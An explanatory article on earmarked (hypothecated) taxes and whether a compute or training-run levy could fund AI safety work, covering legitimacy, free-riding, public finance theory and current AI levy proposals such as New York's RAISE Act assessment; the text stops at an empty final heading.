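# Earmarked Taxes and the Case of an AI Safety Levy: Legitimacy and Free-Riding in Dedicated Funding

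## What earmarked taxes are and why they are disputed

An earmarked tax is a tax whose revenue the law reserves for a named purpose. British writers often call it a "hypothecated tax". American states commonly reserve fuel taxes for highways, and Britain taxes betting to subsidise horse racing. The usual alternative is the general fund, the pool of government revenue from which a legislature pays for most things. With a general fund, the legislature decides how much to raise separately from what to spend it on. Patricia Hewitt, then a Treasury minister, gave the orthodox British view in a Commons answer, saying that governments set spending "according to need rather than the source of the revenue" (Hansard, 1998).

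Some supporters of earmarking expect it to make taxes popular and so protect public services, while others expect it to hold public spending down, according to an Institute for Fiscal Studies paper on earmarking in Britain. *The Earmarking of Government Revenue* (McCleary, 1991), a review of World Bank experience, found that economists have mostly been sceptical. A minority, including James Buchanan, has defended earmarking on theoretical grounds.

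Earmarked taxes draw two recurring complaints. The first is that they lack legitimacy, meaning that the people who pay them or live with the results have no good reason to accept them. The second is that they invite free-riding, which is benefiting from something others pay for while paying less than one's share, or nothing. Each complaint includes several distinct ones, and a levy can be open to one but not another.

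One idea in AI policy is a levy on compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, with the revenue reserved for AI safety work. The levy could fall on chips, on any use of them, or only on training, in which a developer builds a model by running vast numbers of calculations over data. A levy on training alone, called a training-run levy, would usually start above some threshold number of operations. The economist Charles Jones raised a levy on chips as a question in 2025, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*.

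### Strong and weak, full and partial

Earmarking can be strong or weak. Under strong earmarking, the revenue from a tax alone sets how much the government spends on the purpose, so if revenue falls, spending falls too. The British television licence fee, which funds the BBC, comes close to this, and an Institute for Fiscal Studies comment on green taxes calls it perhaps the best example. Under weak earmarking, the tax is labelled for a purpose, but the government decides the spending separately. National Insurance, which is deducted from British pay, is weakly earmarked. As Bhattacharya explains in *Hypothecated taxes are ubiquitous, unfortunately*, contributions go into a fund for pensions and other benefits, but the government tops up the fund as needed.

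Earmarks also differ in whether other money can fund the same purpose. Under a full earmark, the tax is the only source of funding. Britain's Financial Services Compensation Scheme, for example, compensates customers of failed financial firms, and compulsory annual levies on the industry cover both the compensation and the running costs. A partial earmark only adds to other funding. Murray (2018), in *Hypothecated funding for health and social care*, gives the example of adding a penny to income tax for the National Health Service while general taxation still pays for the rest.

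Every earmark in Minnesota is legally partial, but legislators may treat some as full and never consider adding other money, according to *Earmarking State Tax Revenues* (Michael, 2012), a brief for the state's House of Representatives. Bhattacharya sees something similar in Britain's apprenticeship levy. The government could fund apprenticeships directly, but in practice it has relied on levy money that large employers leave unspent.

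The two distinctions partly overlap. A partial earmark is always weak, because someone has to decide how much other money to add, and that decision helps set the total. A full earmark can be strong or weak. For example, a levy can be a regulator's only income while the legislature still decides each year how much of it the regulator may spend. Some American fees are available to the agencies that collect them only if Congress votes to release the money, according to *Federal User Fees* (2015), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A bill that only directed the proceeds of a compute levy to AI safety would not settle whether the earmark was full or partial, or strong or weak.

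### Taxes, fees, assessments and Pigouvian taxes

The word "levy" can refer to more than one kind of charge. Bhattacharya thinks governments use it to obscure that they are taxing.

The OECD's *Revenue Statistics* defines taxes as compulsory, unrequited payments to government. "Unrequited" means that what taxpayers get back does not normally depend on how much they paid. A user fee is requited, as when a visitor pays to enter a national park. A regulator's assessment falls between the two. The regulator charges a whole industry at regular intervals for the cost of supervising it, instead of billing each firm for each service. American national banks pay an assessment twice a year to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the agency that charters and supervises them.

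Whether a charge is voluntary is not enough to separate fees from taxes, because some taxes also fall on activities people choose. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* draws the line roughly there, contrasting charges that follow from a choice, such as entering a park, with charges that rest on the state's power to compel. By that reasoning, a levy on AI training runs would look like a fee, since nobody has to train an AI model. In 2019 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) avoided this problem by testing for compulsion only after the payer has chosen an activity. Vehicle tax counts as compulsory under this test because people who choose to drive a car must pay it.

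A fee differs from a tax in that payers get something commensurate with their money. ONS statisticians ask whether the public body does significant work for the payer at a proportionate price, whether the charge yields a surplus for unrelated activities, and whether the benefit goes mainly to the payer or to a wider group. The charge for a driving test counts as a fee. The charge for land registration counts as a tax because it depends on the property's value rather than the work involved. The levies that fund the Financial Services Compensation Scheme are also taxes, since they mainly benefit customers and the industry at large.

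An AI levy that rose with compute use and paid for research open to everyone would count as a tax on at least two of these grounds. A charge that covered the cost of testing the payer's own model could reasonably count as a fee. However, these are rules for the national accounts, and a court might apply different ones.

A Pigouvian tax is defined by its rate, which equals the cost of the harm that the taxed activity does to others. Helbling's *Externalities* recounts that the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed such a tax on polluters in 1920. Polluters who pay it face the full cost of what they produce, so they produce less. Because the payment itself changes their behaviour, the revenue can go to the general fund without weakening the effect. The rate of an earmarked tax need not match any harm. A legislature could set a compute levy to equal the expected harm from training or to fund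 a chosen safety budget, and there is no reason to expect the two rates to agree.

### Public goods and the benefit principle

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can shut out those who did not pay. National defence is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* also uses a streetlight, because a householder who pays for one cannot stop the neighbours from walking home by it. Suppose two neighbours each value a light at £100 and it costs £150. If they split the bill, each is £25 better off. But each would do better still if the other paid, and neither would gain by paying the whole bill alone, so they may well end up without a light.

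AI safety work is research, testing and oversight meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems. It has features of a public good because a published finding helps rival developers and the public whether or not they paid for it. Whoever does the work bears the costs, which come early. For these reasons, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that too little exploratory safety research will be done.

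One old answer to the question of who should pay is the benefit principle, which holds that people should pay for a public service in proportion to what they gain from it. Fuel taxes for roads are the standard example, since people who burn more fuel generally drive more. The main alternative is the ability-to-pay principle, which bases the tax on the payer's means. *Revisiting the Classical View of Benefit-Based Taxation* (Weinzierl, 2014) shows that Adam Smith combined the two principles by treating income as a measure of both benefit and ability to pay. Later theorists separated them. The benefit principle is hard to apply to public goods, because people who know that their answer will determine their tax have a reason to understate what the good is worth to them.

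McCleary points out that the benefit principle and earmarking, though easily confused, can each exist without the other. A government can pay a benefit tax into the general fund, and it can earmark a tax for people who never paid it, as when a liquor tax pays for schools. An AI safety levy looks more like the liquor tax than the fuel tax. Developers gain something from safety research, if only because customers prefer safe systems, but if the research works, most of the gain goes to people who will never train a model.

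GAO's 2008 guide *Federal User Fees* recommends dividing a programme's costs between users and the general public according to who benefits. Under that rule, ordinary taxpayers would pay a good part of the AI safety bill. Making developers pay all of it requires another argument, and the obvious one is Pigou's argument that those who create a risk should bear its cost.

### Four things that "free-riding" can mean

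Free riders, in the standard sense, are potential contributors who do not contribute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the problem arises when each member of a group benefits mainly from what the others contribute and is likely to lose more than it gains by contributing. An AI developer that spends nothing on safety research, for example, can still read what its competitors publish. If every developer relies on the others to do the research, it may never be done. There is then a free-rider problem even though no one is free riding, because there is no research to benefit from. The usual remedy is to make payment compulsory.

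However, a compulsory levy can lead governments to compete for developers and free-ride on one another. A state or country that doesn't tax compute may draw developers and data centres away from one that does, while still benefiting from the safety research the other funds. Requiring every firm within one jurisdiction to pay does not prevent this, and raising the rate probably makes it worse. Climate policy has the same structure among nations. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether and how the idea of a public good applies to advanced AI.

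"Free-riding" can also describe a dedicated fund that collects revenue other public bodies would otherwise have received. Michael gives the example of Minnesota, which reserves its fuel tax for highways and exempts fuel that bears this tax from the general sales tax. The exemption cost the general fund an estimated $759 million in fiscal year 2012, a little under 90 per cent of what the fuel tax raised. So the state's other programmes would otherwise have shared most of the highway money. A compute levy that developers could deduct from their other taxes would raise the same doubt.

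Finally, a legislature can free-ride on the fund by withdrawing what it used to spend on the same purpose and using it elsewhere, leaving the total little changed. Economists call the dedicated money fungible to the extent that such replacement is easy. A fund's additionality is the extent to which it causes spending that would not otherwise have happened. In 2008 Minnesota voters ratified a constitutional amendment that raised the sales tax for natural resources, arts and cultural heritage, and that forbids using the new money to replace existing funding. Michael judges the ban difficult to enforce. Murray describes the underlying problem in British cases: after the first year or so, nobody can know what general taxation would have provided without the earmark.

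Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. A compulsory levy stops firms from withholding contributions, but it also gives them a reason to relocate and gives the legislature a steady source of money to rely on.

### Four questions about legitimacy

The simplest question is whether the body that imposes the levy has the legal authority to do so. In the United States, according to GAO, an agency needs one authority to charge a fee and another to keep and spend the proceeds, and Congress can grant the first without the second. A general statute from 1952 lets agencies charge for "a service or thing of value", which fits testing a developer's model better than funding research for the world's benefit.

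A lawful levy may still lack consent. Voters can consent through a referendum, as in Minnesota, or their elected representatives can consent through an ordinary vote, and the firms that pay may or may not be included. Governments earmark taxes partly to win this consent. Smith and Hellowell (2023), in *Managing the politics of earmarked health taxes*, describe earmarking as a strong signal to the public about what new taxes will fund. But if the earmark is weak and total spending on that purpose does not rise, people do not get what they agreed to.

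Another dispute is whether a tax's incidence, the final distribution of its burden, is fair. The firms that send in the payments may not be the ones that bear the burden. A developer can pass a compute levy on to customers through higher prices, or absorb it at the expense of shareholders. Whether the result is fair depends on the standard used, and benefit, ability to pay and responsibility for harm can lead to three different conclusions. For example, a levy that raises the price of a student's chatbot subscription does badly on ability to pay, even if it can be defended as a charge on risk.

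The remaining question is who decides how the money is spent and who checks. The health organisation Resolve to Save Lives (2026) warns in a primer on earmarking that money sent directly to autonomous bodies or dedicated funds may bypass both the legislature's vote on spending and regular audits. Bhattacharya suspects that such arrangements are often intended to avoid these controls.

The payers may also have too much influence over the regulator. GAO advises agencies to consult widely and to publish how they calculate and use their fees, partly to counter the appearance that fee-payers have undue influence. Such influence would be hard to avoid in an AI safety fund, because many of the people best able to judge safety research work for the companies that would pay the levy.

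## The levies on AI that have been proposed or enacted

Legislators, economists and scientific bodies have suggested dozens of charges on AI. Few would pay for AI safety work. Some would fund a regulator, others would buy computers or support AI research in general, and most would help replace the tax revenue that governments would lose if software took over paid work. The charges also differ in what they fall on (chips, data centres, a company's sales or a model's output) and in who has to pay them.

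### New York's assessment on large developers

New York has enacted a charge to fund AI oversight. Starting on 1 January 2027, its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, requires the largest AI developers to cover the state's cost of administering the law. California and Illinois have also enacted oversight laws for the most powerful models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

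The Act applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers pay, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded newcomer could therefore train an enormous model and owe nothing until the year after its revenue passed that threshold.

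A new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will administer the law. Each large developer must file a disclosure statement listing its owners, addresses and contact people, and renew it at least every two years. The department charges the large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed its statement and paid its share.

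New York's assessment is the reverse of a strong earmark, because the office's spending determines the charge. A slump in AI sales would not cut the office's income unless it pushed every developer below the revenue threshold, and a boom would not add to it. Each developer's bill also depends on how many others pay, so if one large developer left New York, the rest would have to split roughly the same total.

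The RAISE Act leaves the formula for the shares to regulators. In any pro rata assessment, a firm pays

C × (x ÷ X)

where C is the cost that the regulator needs to recover, x is the firm's own amount of whatever the regulator measures, and X is the total of x across all the firms that pay. The Act defines C, at least roughly, but not x. Suppose the office costs $6 million a year and three developers have revenues of $30 billion, $15 billion and $5 billion. Equal shares would cost them $2 million each. Shares based on revenue would cost them $3.6 million, $1.8 million and $0.6 million. Shares based on training compute could even reverse that order, if the company with the smallest sales had done the most training. The office has a general power to make rules under the Act and could presumably choose any of these. The Act also sets no ceiling on the costs and no timetable for payment.

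These sums are tiny for the companies concerned. Even $2 million is only 0.4 per cent of the revenue at which a developer starts to pay, so the formula is unlikely to affect whether anyone trains a model. The formula would matter much more if a legislature used the same clause to fund a research programme costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

The penalties are small too. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its statement or to correct false information in it. If a developer misses a payment, the office can levy a penalty equal to the assessment owed. The ban on operating without paying is a far more serious sanction, if New York is willing to enforce it.

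The money pays for a fairly narrow set of tasks. The office will take reports of serious incidents, which developers must normally send within 72 hours. By default, developers will also send it a summary every three months of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It will keep a public list of large developers and, from 2028, write an annual report. This oversight counts as AI safety work, but none of it is research into making models safer, and the Act does not direct the office to test models itself.

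### How New York's financial regulator already lives on assessments

The Department of Financial Services has long experience with this kind of funding. Harris (2025), then its superintendent, told state legislators in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget* that the department was "fully funded through assessments on regulated entities" and received nothing from the general fund. It regulated more than 3,000 institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets.

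The same testimony gives reason for caution, since it describes how the state passes part of the assessment revenue on to other programmes with some connection to insurance, including firefighter training, newborn health screening and free vaccinations for children. The RAISE Act limits the AI assessment to the cost of administering the Act, which should rule out similar uses, although the phrase "indirect costs" leaves some room for argument.

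Harris also described the department she had joined more than three years earlier as underfunded and understaffed, though she did not blame the assessments. A regulator that can charge a rich industry for its costs may still spend too little, because someone has to approve a bigger budget before the regulator can bill for it.

According to her figures, the department has more than 60 people on its virtual currency team and hired more than 25 experts for a new team overseeing pharmacy benefit managers, the firms that run prescription drug plans. An AI office of either size would probably cost between a few million and the low tens of millions of dollars a year.

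A federal proposal would extend the same principle to testing. In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for licensing AI companies the way the United States licenses national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that charter fees would fund a new National AI Charter Authority. The authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, oversee compliance and manage federal testing, while Congress would decide whether to approve larger companies.

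Jayapal's framework is not yet a bill, and it does not define "AI company", so nobody can say how many firms would pay. Companies would need new approval every ten years. If they paid only on approval, the authority's income would be irregular and bear little relation to its workload, a problem an annual fee would avoid.

### A levy for research and computing in Australia

In October 2026 the Australian Academy of Science proposed a levy on the revenue of AI providers, data-centre operators and hyperscalers (companies that run cloud computing on a very large scale). The Academy's *Data centres alone won't make Australia an AI nation* sets the rate at 2.5 per cent. The proceeds could fund national computing infrastructure and AI research, though not specifically research on safety. The Academy modelled the levy on those that support Australia's rural research.

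The Academy wants Australia to develop AI rather than just host other countries' data centres. It had previously called for A$200 million a year over ten years for high-performance computing and data. A 2.5 per cent levy would have to apply to A$8 billion of annual revenue to raise that much. The Academy did not specify in its announcement whether the levy would apply to Australian or worldwide revenue, a choice that would greatly affect the yield.

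The Australian Academy of Science submission treats safety separately from the levy, as a matter for regulation. Companies that train high-risk AI agents in Australia, or use Australian infrastructure, would have to prove that their systems are safe, pay for that proof themselves, and report serious problems. Some of the levy's money for AI research might still go to safety, but the announcement doesn't reserve a share for it. Safety researchers would have to compete with everyone else for time on the new supercomputers.

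A data tax proposed in 2023 named safety research as one of its purposes, which is unusual. Most people who write about taxing AI worry about jobs and government budgets.

### Taxes meant to replace lost revenue

If AI does more of the work, less income goes to wages, and governments that rely on taxing wages collect less. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood start from this problem in a January 2026 paper for the Brookings Institution. Their summary, reprinted in Bond Case Briefs' *The Future of Tax Policy* (2026), lists taxes on robots and computing power, and fees on AI-generated tokens, among the common proposals. Tokens are the small units of text or other data that a model processes and produces.

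Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the most that a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income going to the owners of capital, and ε is an elasticity that measures roughly how much the taxable labour base shrinks as the tax on it rises. If ε is 0.5 and α rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the ceiling falls from about 46 per cent of GDP to about 18 per cent. These values are only illustrative, but they show why economists who expect rapid automation want a new tax base. The sums involved are far larger than any safety budget.

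Korinek and Lockwood distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that firms use as productive capital. They would tax the first and try not to discourage the second, at least while humans remain the main consumers. A levy on training runs would conflict with this approach because it would tax investment, since developers train models to sell services later. But their objection to taxing investment concerns the best way to raise general revenue, and a small levy to pay for safety could have a different justification. They add that taxing the resources that highly capable AI systems accumulate for themselves may eventually become desirable.

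Irwin and colleagues develop the consumption side of this into a token tax, a percentage surcharge on the tokens that an AI provider bills to its users. At 10 per cent, a provider would owe 10 cents on each $1 it billed. The tax would cover only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sold to another would be exempt. AI companies below a revenue threshold would also be exempt. The country where the customer uses the tokens would collect the tax, even if the model ran on servers elsewhere.

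The cloud company that runs the model would collect the tax. It would first try to check the provider's token count from the outside, using its own records. If that failed, it would charge a standard rate based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would get access to the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues concede that the first two methods are unsolved research problems, so for now the tax would depend on the auditors' access, which is the most intrusive method.

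They also consider a compute levy, a tax on FLOPs, the individual calculations a computer performs. They accept that it may be easier to audit than a token tax and say the two could work together. They want the revenue to protect public budgets and living standards, so neither tax would be a safety levy. They think AI safety research has paid too much attention to dangerous capabilities and too little to economic risks.

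Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, gives a broader view of the options in the United States. The catalogue, from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, contains:

- ten taxes and fees on data centres
- two on chips and computer equipment
- three on data
- ten on AI companies and their products
- four on automation, which employers would pay
- five general tax reforms

None of the 34 headings is a training-run levy or a safety levy. The closest are a cloud computing tax, a tax on computer equipment, a tariff or export fee on AI chips, and the token tax. Ramzanali wants taxes to raise revenue, make data centres bear the costs they impose on their neighbours, discourage layoffs and limit concentrated power.

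Ramzanali gives a practical reason to look beyond the ordinary corporate income tax, which is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so do not pay it at the federal level. A safety levy on profits would likewise raise nothing from some of the companies whose models cause the most concern, whereas a levy on compute, tokens or revenue would reach them.

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) sorts the federal options by aim: spreading the gains from AI more fairly, addressing specific harms, or acquiring a public stake in the companies. A safety levy fits best under the second, although taxes on specific harms are usually Pigouvian and need no earmark. The abstract of a paper on AI taxation carried by TaxProf Blog lists paying for oversight as a separate goal, saying that such taxes can "fund regulatory capacity" as well as correct harm and redistribute costs and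 gains.

Many proposals are too vague to compare in detail. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) describes many levies meant to make up for lost jobs, whose proponents have trouble defining what they would tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, asked, "What counts as one robot?" The following four are specific enough to compare.

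| Charge | What it falls on | Who pays | Where the money goes | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York assessment (RAISE Act) | The state's cost of running the law, in pro rata shares | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Administering the law | Enacted, from 1 January 2027 |
| Federal charter fees (Broadband Breakfast) | Charters to operate | AI companies, not yet defined | A charter authority, including federal testing | Framework, not a bill |
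| Australian levy (Australian Academy of Science) | 2.5 per cent of revenue | AI providers, hyperscalers and data-centre operators | National computing infrastructure and AI research | Proposal to a parliamentary inquiry |
| Token tax (Irwin and colleagues) | Tokens billed for final consumption | AI providers above a revenue threshold | The government, with no reserved purpose | Academic proposal |

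### What Congress pays for without a levy

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main American testing body for AI, depends on ordinary appropriations. It is part of the Commerce Department and was previously called the AI Safety Institute. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026.

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed ten times as much in June 2026. Their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2029, as Roll Call (2026) reported. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. A levy at the Australian Academy's rate of 2.5 per cent would raise $100 million from $4 billion of revenue.

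The draft also included a small charge on industry. According to Roll Call, CAISI would have received any fees from licensing independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that check how developers manage risk. The fees would have been a partial earmark. The organizations would have paid them, but could be expected to pass the cost on to the developers that hired them.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would override so many state laws (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). The sponsors later split it into separate bills. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor as of mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee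 this Summer*).

The safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules, receive incident reports and license verification organizations. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no fee or appropriation to pay for any of this.

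The July bill might also have undercut New York's assessment. It would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas of frontier AI safety, and the summary lists the RAISE Act as one of its targets. If New York could not enforce that act's obligations, it would have little left to charge for. Trahan's office published a revised summary on 19 November, under which more protective state laws would stay in place, but the revised bill text was still not out a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

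By early December, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act were also before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The comparison covers the regulators' powers but not their budgets, so the best indication of who would pay is who would do the testing.

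The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. The government would have to pay those evaluators, and the companies themselves pay very well for the skills they would need. Of the three bills, this one probably most needs dependable funding, whether from the general fund or from an assessment like New York's. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

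MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on independent verification organizations instead. The July version of FRONTIER would require very large developers, defined as those with at least $5 billion in gross revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development, to retain one. Presumably each developer would pay its verifier directly, so there would be no tax revenue for a legislature to divert. The White House's SI Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

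Direct payment makes the verifier financially dependent on the company it checks. To address this, the July bill called for an annual GAO report on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. But even an independent verifier would check only its own client's models and safeguards, so research that every developer could use would still need another source of money.

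## Deciding whether to earmark at all

A legislature that wants to fund safety research for everyone's use can reserve a tax for it or vote the money each year from the general fund. Most economists prefer the general fund because, if a government already spends wisely, limiting its choices can only make things worse. McCleary points out that this argument treats the government as a single decision-maker. The theoretical case for earmarking starts from the fact that budgets result from votes, bargains and changes of government.

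### Voting on a tax and its purpose together

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 that a parliament should vote on each spending proposal together with the taxes that would pay for it, and that the package should need almost everyone's support. He believed the rich were using their political power to push taxes onto the poor. He wanted more people to have the vote, but he expected that under simple majority rule the poor would exploit the rich in the same way.

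An example shows why he joined the two demands. Suppose a footbridge costs £90 and is worth £50, £40 and £10 to the three people who would use it. Its total value is £100, so it is worth building. If each person pays £30, two of them will vote for it and the third will lose £20. If they pay £45, £37 and £8 instead, all three gain. Whenever a project is worth more than it costs, the cost can be divided in a way that everyone could accept. Voters can look for that division only if they vote on the project and its funding together, and they have a reason to look only if the losers can block the project.

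Under strict unanimity, one person could hold out for a better deal. Later writers have put Wicksell's "near unanimity" anywhere from three-quarters to nine-tenths of the vote. His critics still thought the scheme unworkable, objecting that nobody would volunteer money for a public good. Wicksell agreed that nobody would, but he wanted people to consent to a package that would then bind them all, rather than decide individually whether to pay.

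Wicksell's thesis strongly influenced the American economist James Buchanan. In *The broken bridge of public finance*, Shughart and Smith (2020) write that Buchanan saw dedicated taxes as a bridge between taxing and spending, which would make politicians face the same trade-offs as a household. They argue that legislatures have since destroyed this link by moving earmarked money to unrelated programmes.

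### The general fund as a tied sale

*The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (Buchanan, 1963) gave the idea its standard form, and *Public Finance in Democratic Process* (Buchanan, 1967) restated it at greater length. Shoppers normally decide separately how much sugar and how much petrol to buy. A taxpayer under a general fund is more like a customer in a shop that sells the two only as a package, in proportions the shop has fixed, which economists call a tied sale. Under earmarking, the taxpayer can choose the amount of each service separately.

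Suppose a voter values the q-th unit of service A at 10 − q and the q-th unit of service B at 6 − q, and each unit of either service costs the voter 2 in tax. If the services come up for separate votes, the voter wants more of each until the next unit is no longer worth its price:

A: 10 − q = 2, so q = 8

B: 6 − q = 2, so q = 4

Now suppose a budget office ties the services together, one unit of B for each unit of A. A pair costs 4 and is worth (10 − q) + (6 − q), or 16 − 2q, so the voter stops at 6 pairs. The voter loses 1 by missing out on the seventh and eighth units of A, which are worth 3 and 2 and cost 2 each. The voter loses another 3 by paying for the fifth and sixth units of B, which are worth 1 and 0 and also cost 2 each. The total loss is 4.

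The voter's tax bill is 24 in both cases, so the whole loss comes from the mix of A and B. If the budget office had offered two units of A for each unit of B, the voter would have chosen 8 units of A and 4 of B again and lost nothing. In this model, the general fund harms the voter only to the extent that the budget office sets a different mix from the one the voter would choose.

Tying can also change how much the voter wants to spend in total. With three units of A to every two of B, the voter would want about 12.3 units instead of 12, but with three units of A to every one of B, the figure falls to 11.2. Buchanan found that, for modest departures from the ideal mix, total spending rises if the mix favours the service with more elastic demand, meaning the one whose demand responds more to price, and falls if it favours the other. In the example, demand for B is more elastic.

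Buchanan's illustration was a town with a fire service and a police force. Voting on each service separately, his voter would spend $16 on fire protection and $24 on police. If the town split every tax dollar equally between them, the voter would support a total of about $45, or a little over $22 for each. The police would lose less than $2, and the fire service would gain about $6 because the voter cares enough about policing to keep paying for the package.

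Buchanan predicted from this who would support earmarks and who would oppose them. Supporters of a service with elastic demand have the most to gain from a general fund, because they can draw on the public's attachment to other services. He expected officials who want a bigger budget to favour the general fund too, and taxpayers' associations to favour earmarks. He offered these predictions as hypotheses to test. If correct, they would help explain why some people support earmarking as a way to hold down public spending.

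### When voters disagree

The result depends on several simplifications. Buchanan assumed that each unit of a service costs the same, that each voter pays a fixed share of that cost, and that the services take up only a small part of people's income. He also assumed that voters know the mix before they vote. In practice they often have to guess it, which further weakens the case for the general fund. But Buchanan also left out the time and trouble of holding so many separate votes, and he conceded that the general fund looks better once these are included.

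A larger simplification is that he modeled the choice of only one person. Economists including Charles Goetz in 1968 and Edgar Browning in 1975 extended the analysis, and its conclusion is much less certain under majority voting. A majority vote on the amount of a service tends to settle on what the median voter wants, the person in the middle when voters are lined up by the amount they prefer. The vote takes no account of how strongly everyone else feels.

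Suppose the voter has two neighbours, and each of the three pays 2 in tax for every unit. One neighbour has the same tastes as the voter. The other values A at 8 − q and B at 14 − q, and so wants much more B. Separate votes still produce 8 units of A and 4 of B, because two of the three voters want exactly that. A tied vote still produces 6 pairs. The two like-minded voters each lose 4 from the tie, as before, but their neighbour gains 16, so the group as a whole is better off by 8. With some other numbers, the group would be better off with separate votes, so theory alone does not show which system serves voters better once their tastes differ.

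McCleary notes that the two systems give the same result if all voters have the same preferences, or if the same voters are in the middle on both the mix and the size of the budget.

Bös (1999), in *Earmarked Taxation*, objects that whoever organises the vote will have an interest in the result. An agency that can offer voters 12 units of A or none will win approval for 12, even from the voter who would have chosen 8, because 12 units are worth more to that voter in total than the 24 they cost. So separate votes protect taxpayers only if taxpayers, or people who share their interests, decide what goes on the ballot.

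Bös then built a model closer to parliamentary government. One minister collects the tax and knows more than parliament about how willing people are to pay it. Another provides the service and knows more about its real cost. Parliament has to reward both for telling the truth. Bös found earmarking less likely to be the best policy in this setting than in the traditional model of a single, fully informed planner. Vote-maximising parliaments earmark more readily than welfare-maximising ones, but at inefficiently high cost.

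### Tying a successor's hands

Another argument for earmarking is that a government may not trust the next one to spend the money well. This argument has little to do with what voters want today.

In *Political uncertainty and the earmarking of environmental taxes*, Brett and Keen (2000) try to explain why governments so often earmark the revenue from environmental taxes, when most economists would use it to cut other taxes. In their model, a "green" politician in office may lose power to someone who would, in the green politician's view, waste the money. Earmarking it for an environmental programme is inefficient because the money can no longer move to a better use, but the politician may accept that inefficiency to keep the money from a successor.

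Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Say that £1 in the general fund is worth the full £1 to the green politician if the greens stay in power, but only 20p if their opponents get to spend it. An earmarked £1 is worth 80p whoever wins. If the chance of losing office is p, then £1 in the general fund is worth, on average,

(1 − p) + 0.2p = 1 − 0.8p

This falls below 80p once p exceeds a quarter. A politician will earmark the money if they expect to lose, but not if they feel safe. Brett and Keen likewise found that, among green politicians, the politically weak are the most likely to earmark.

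They also found that earmarking lets such a politician set a higher pollution tax, because someone who expects a successor to squander the revenue has less reason to collect it. The tax is still below the Pigouvian rate, which equals the harm from the pollution.

Marsiliani and Renström (2000), in *Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy*, studied a related problem, in which the best policy to promise is no longer the best one to carry out later. In their two-period model, an elected decision-maker chooses taxes, public goods and spending on pollution control. They describe earmarking as a partial commitment. Earmarking rules helped hold later decisions to the original plan, but could not fully achieve what a binding promise would have.

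Glazer and Proost (2007), in *Earmarking*, ask why a later government would respect an earmark at all. A legislature can repeal an earmark in an ordinary law by an ordinary vote. Probably the most such an earmark can do is make the change visible, since a government that wants the money has to repeal the earmark or get round it, and the people who benefit from the fund will complain. An earmark in a constitution is harder to remove, even if it is a bad one. Governments short of money have often found ways round both kinds.

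Keen (2022) argues against earmarking in *Environmental Taxation in Developing Countries* because an earmark that limits spending constrains the budget too much, while one that does not misleads taxpayers. The commitment argument accepts the constraint on the budget, but it cannot justify an earmark that does not limit spending.

Glazer and Proost suggest that governments combine policies so that voters can judge an agency's competence. Suppose half of all agencies are competent and always design good programmes, worth 1 each, while the rest always design bad ones, worth −1 each. If voters approve a programme that they cannot evaluate, its expected value is zero. If they approve it only after the same agency has done well on something they can evaluate, the expected value rises to a half. More generally, if a share γ of agencies is competent, waiting for this evidence raises the expected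 value by 1 − γ, so the advantage shrinks as competent agencies become more common.

This could apply to AI, because outsiders may find it easier to judge whether an agency tests models promptly and accurately than whether it chooses promising research. An agency could earn trust through testing before it got the research budget. However, Glazer and Proost say their argument does not require the revenue from one policy to pay for the other. It supports giving related jobs to one agency much more than it supports an earmarked tax.

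### The cost of a rigid budget

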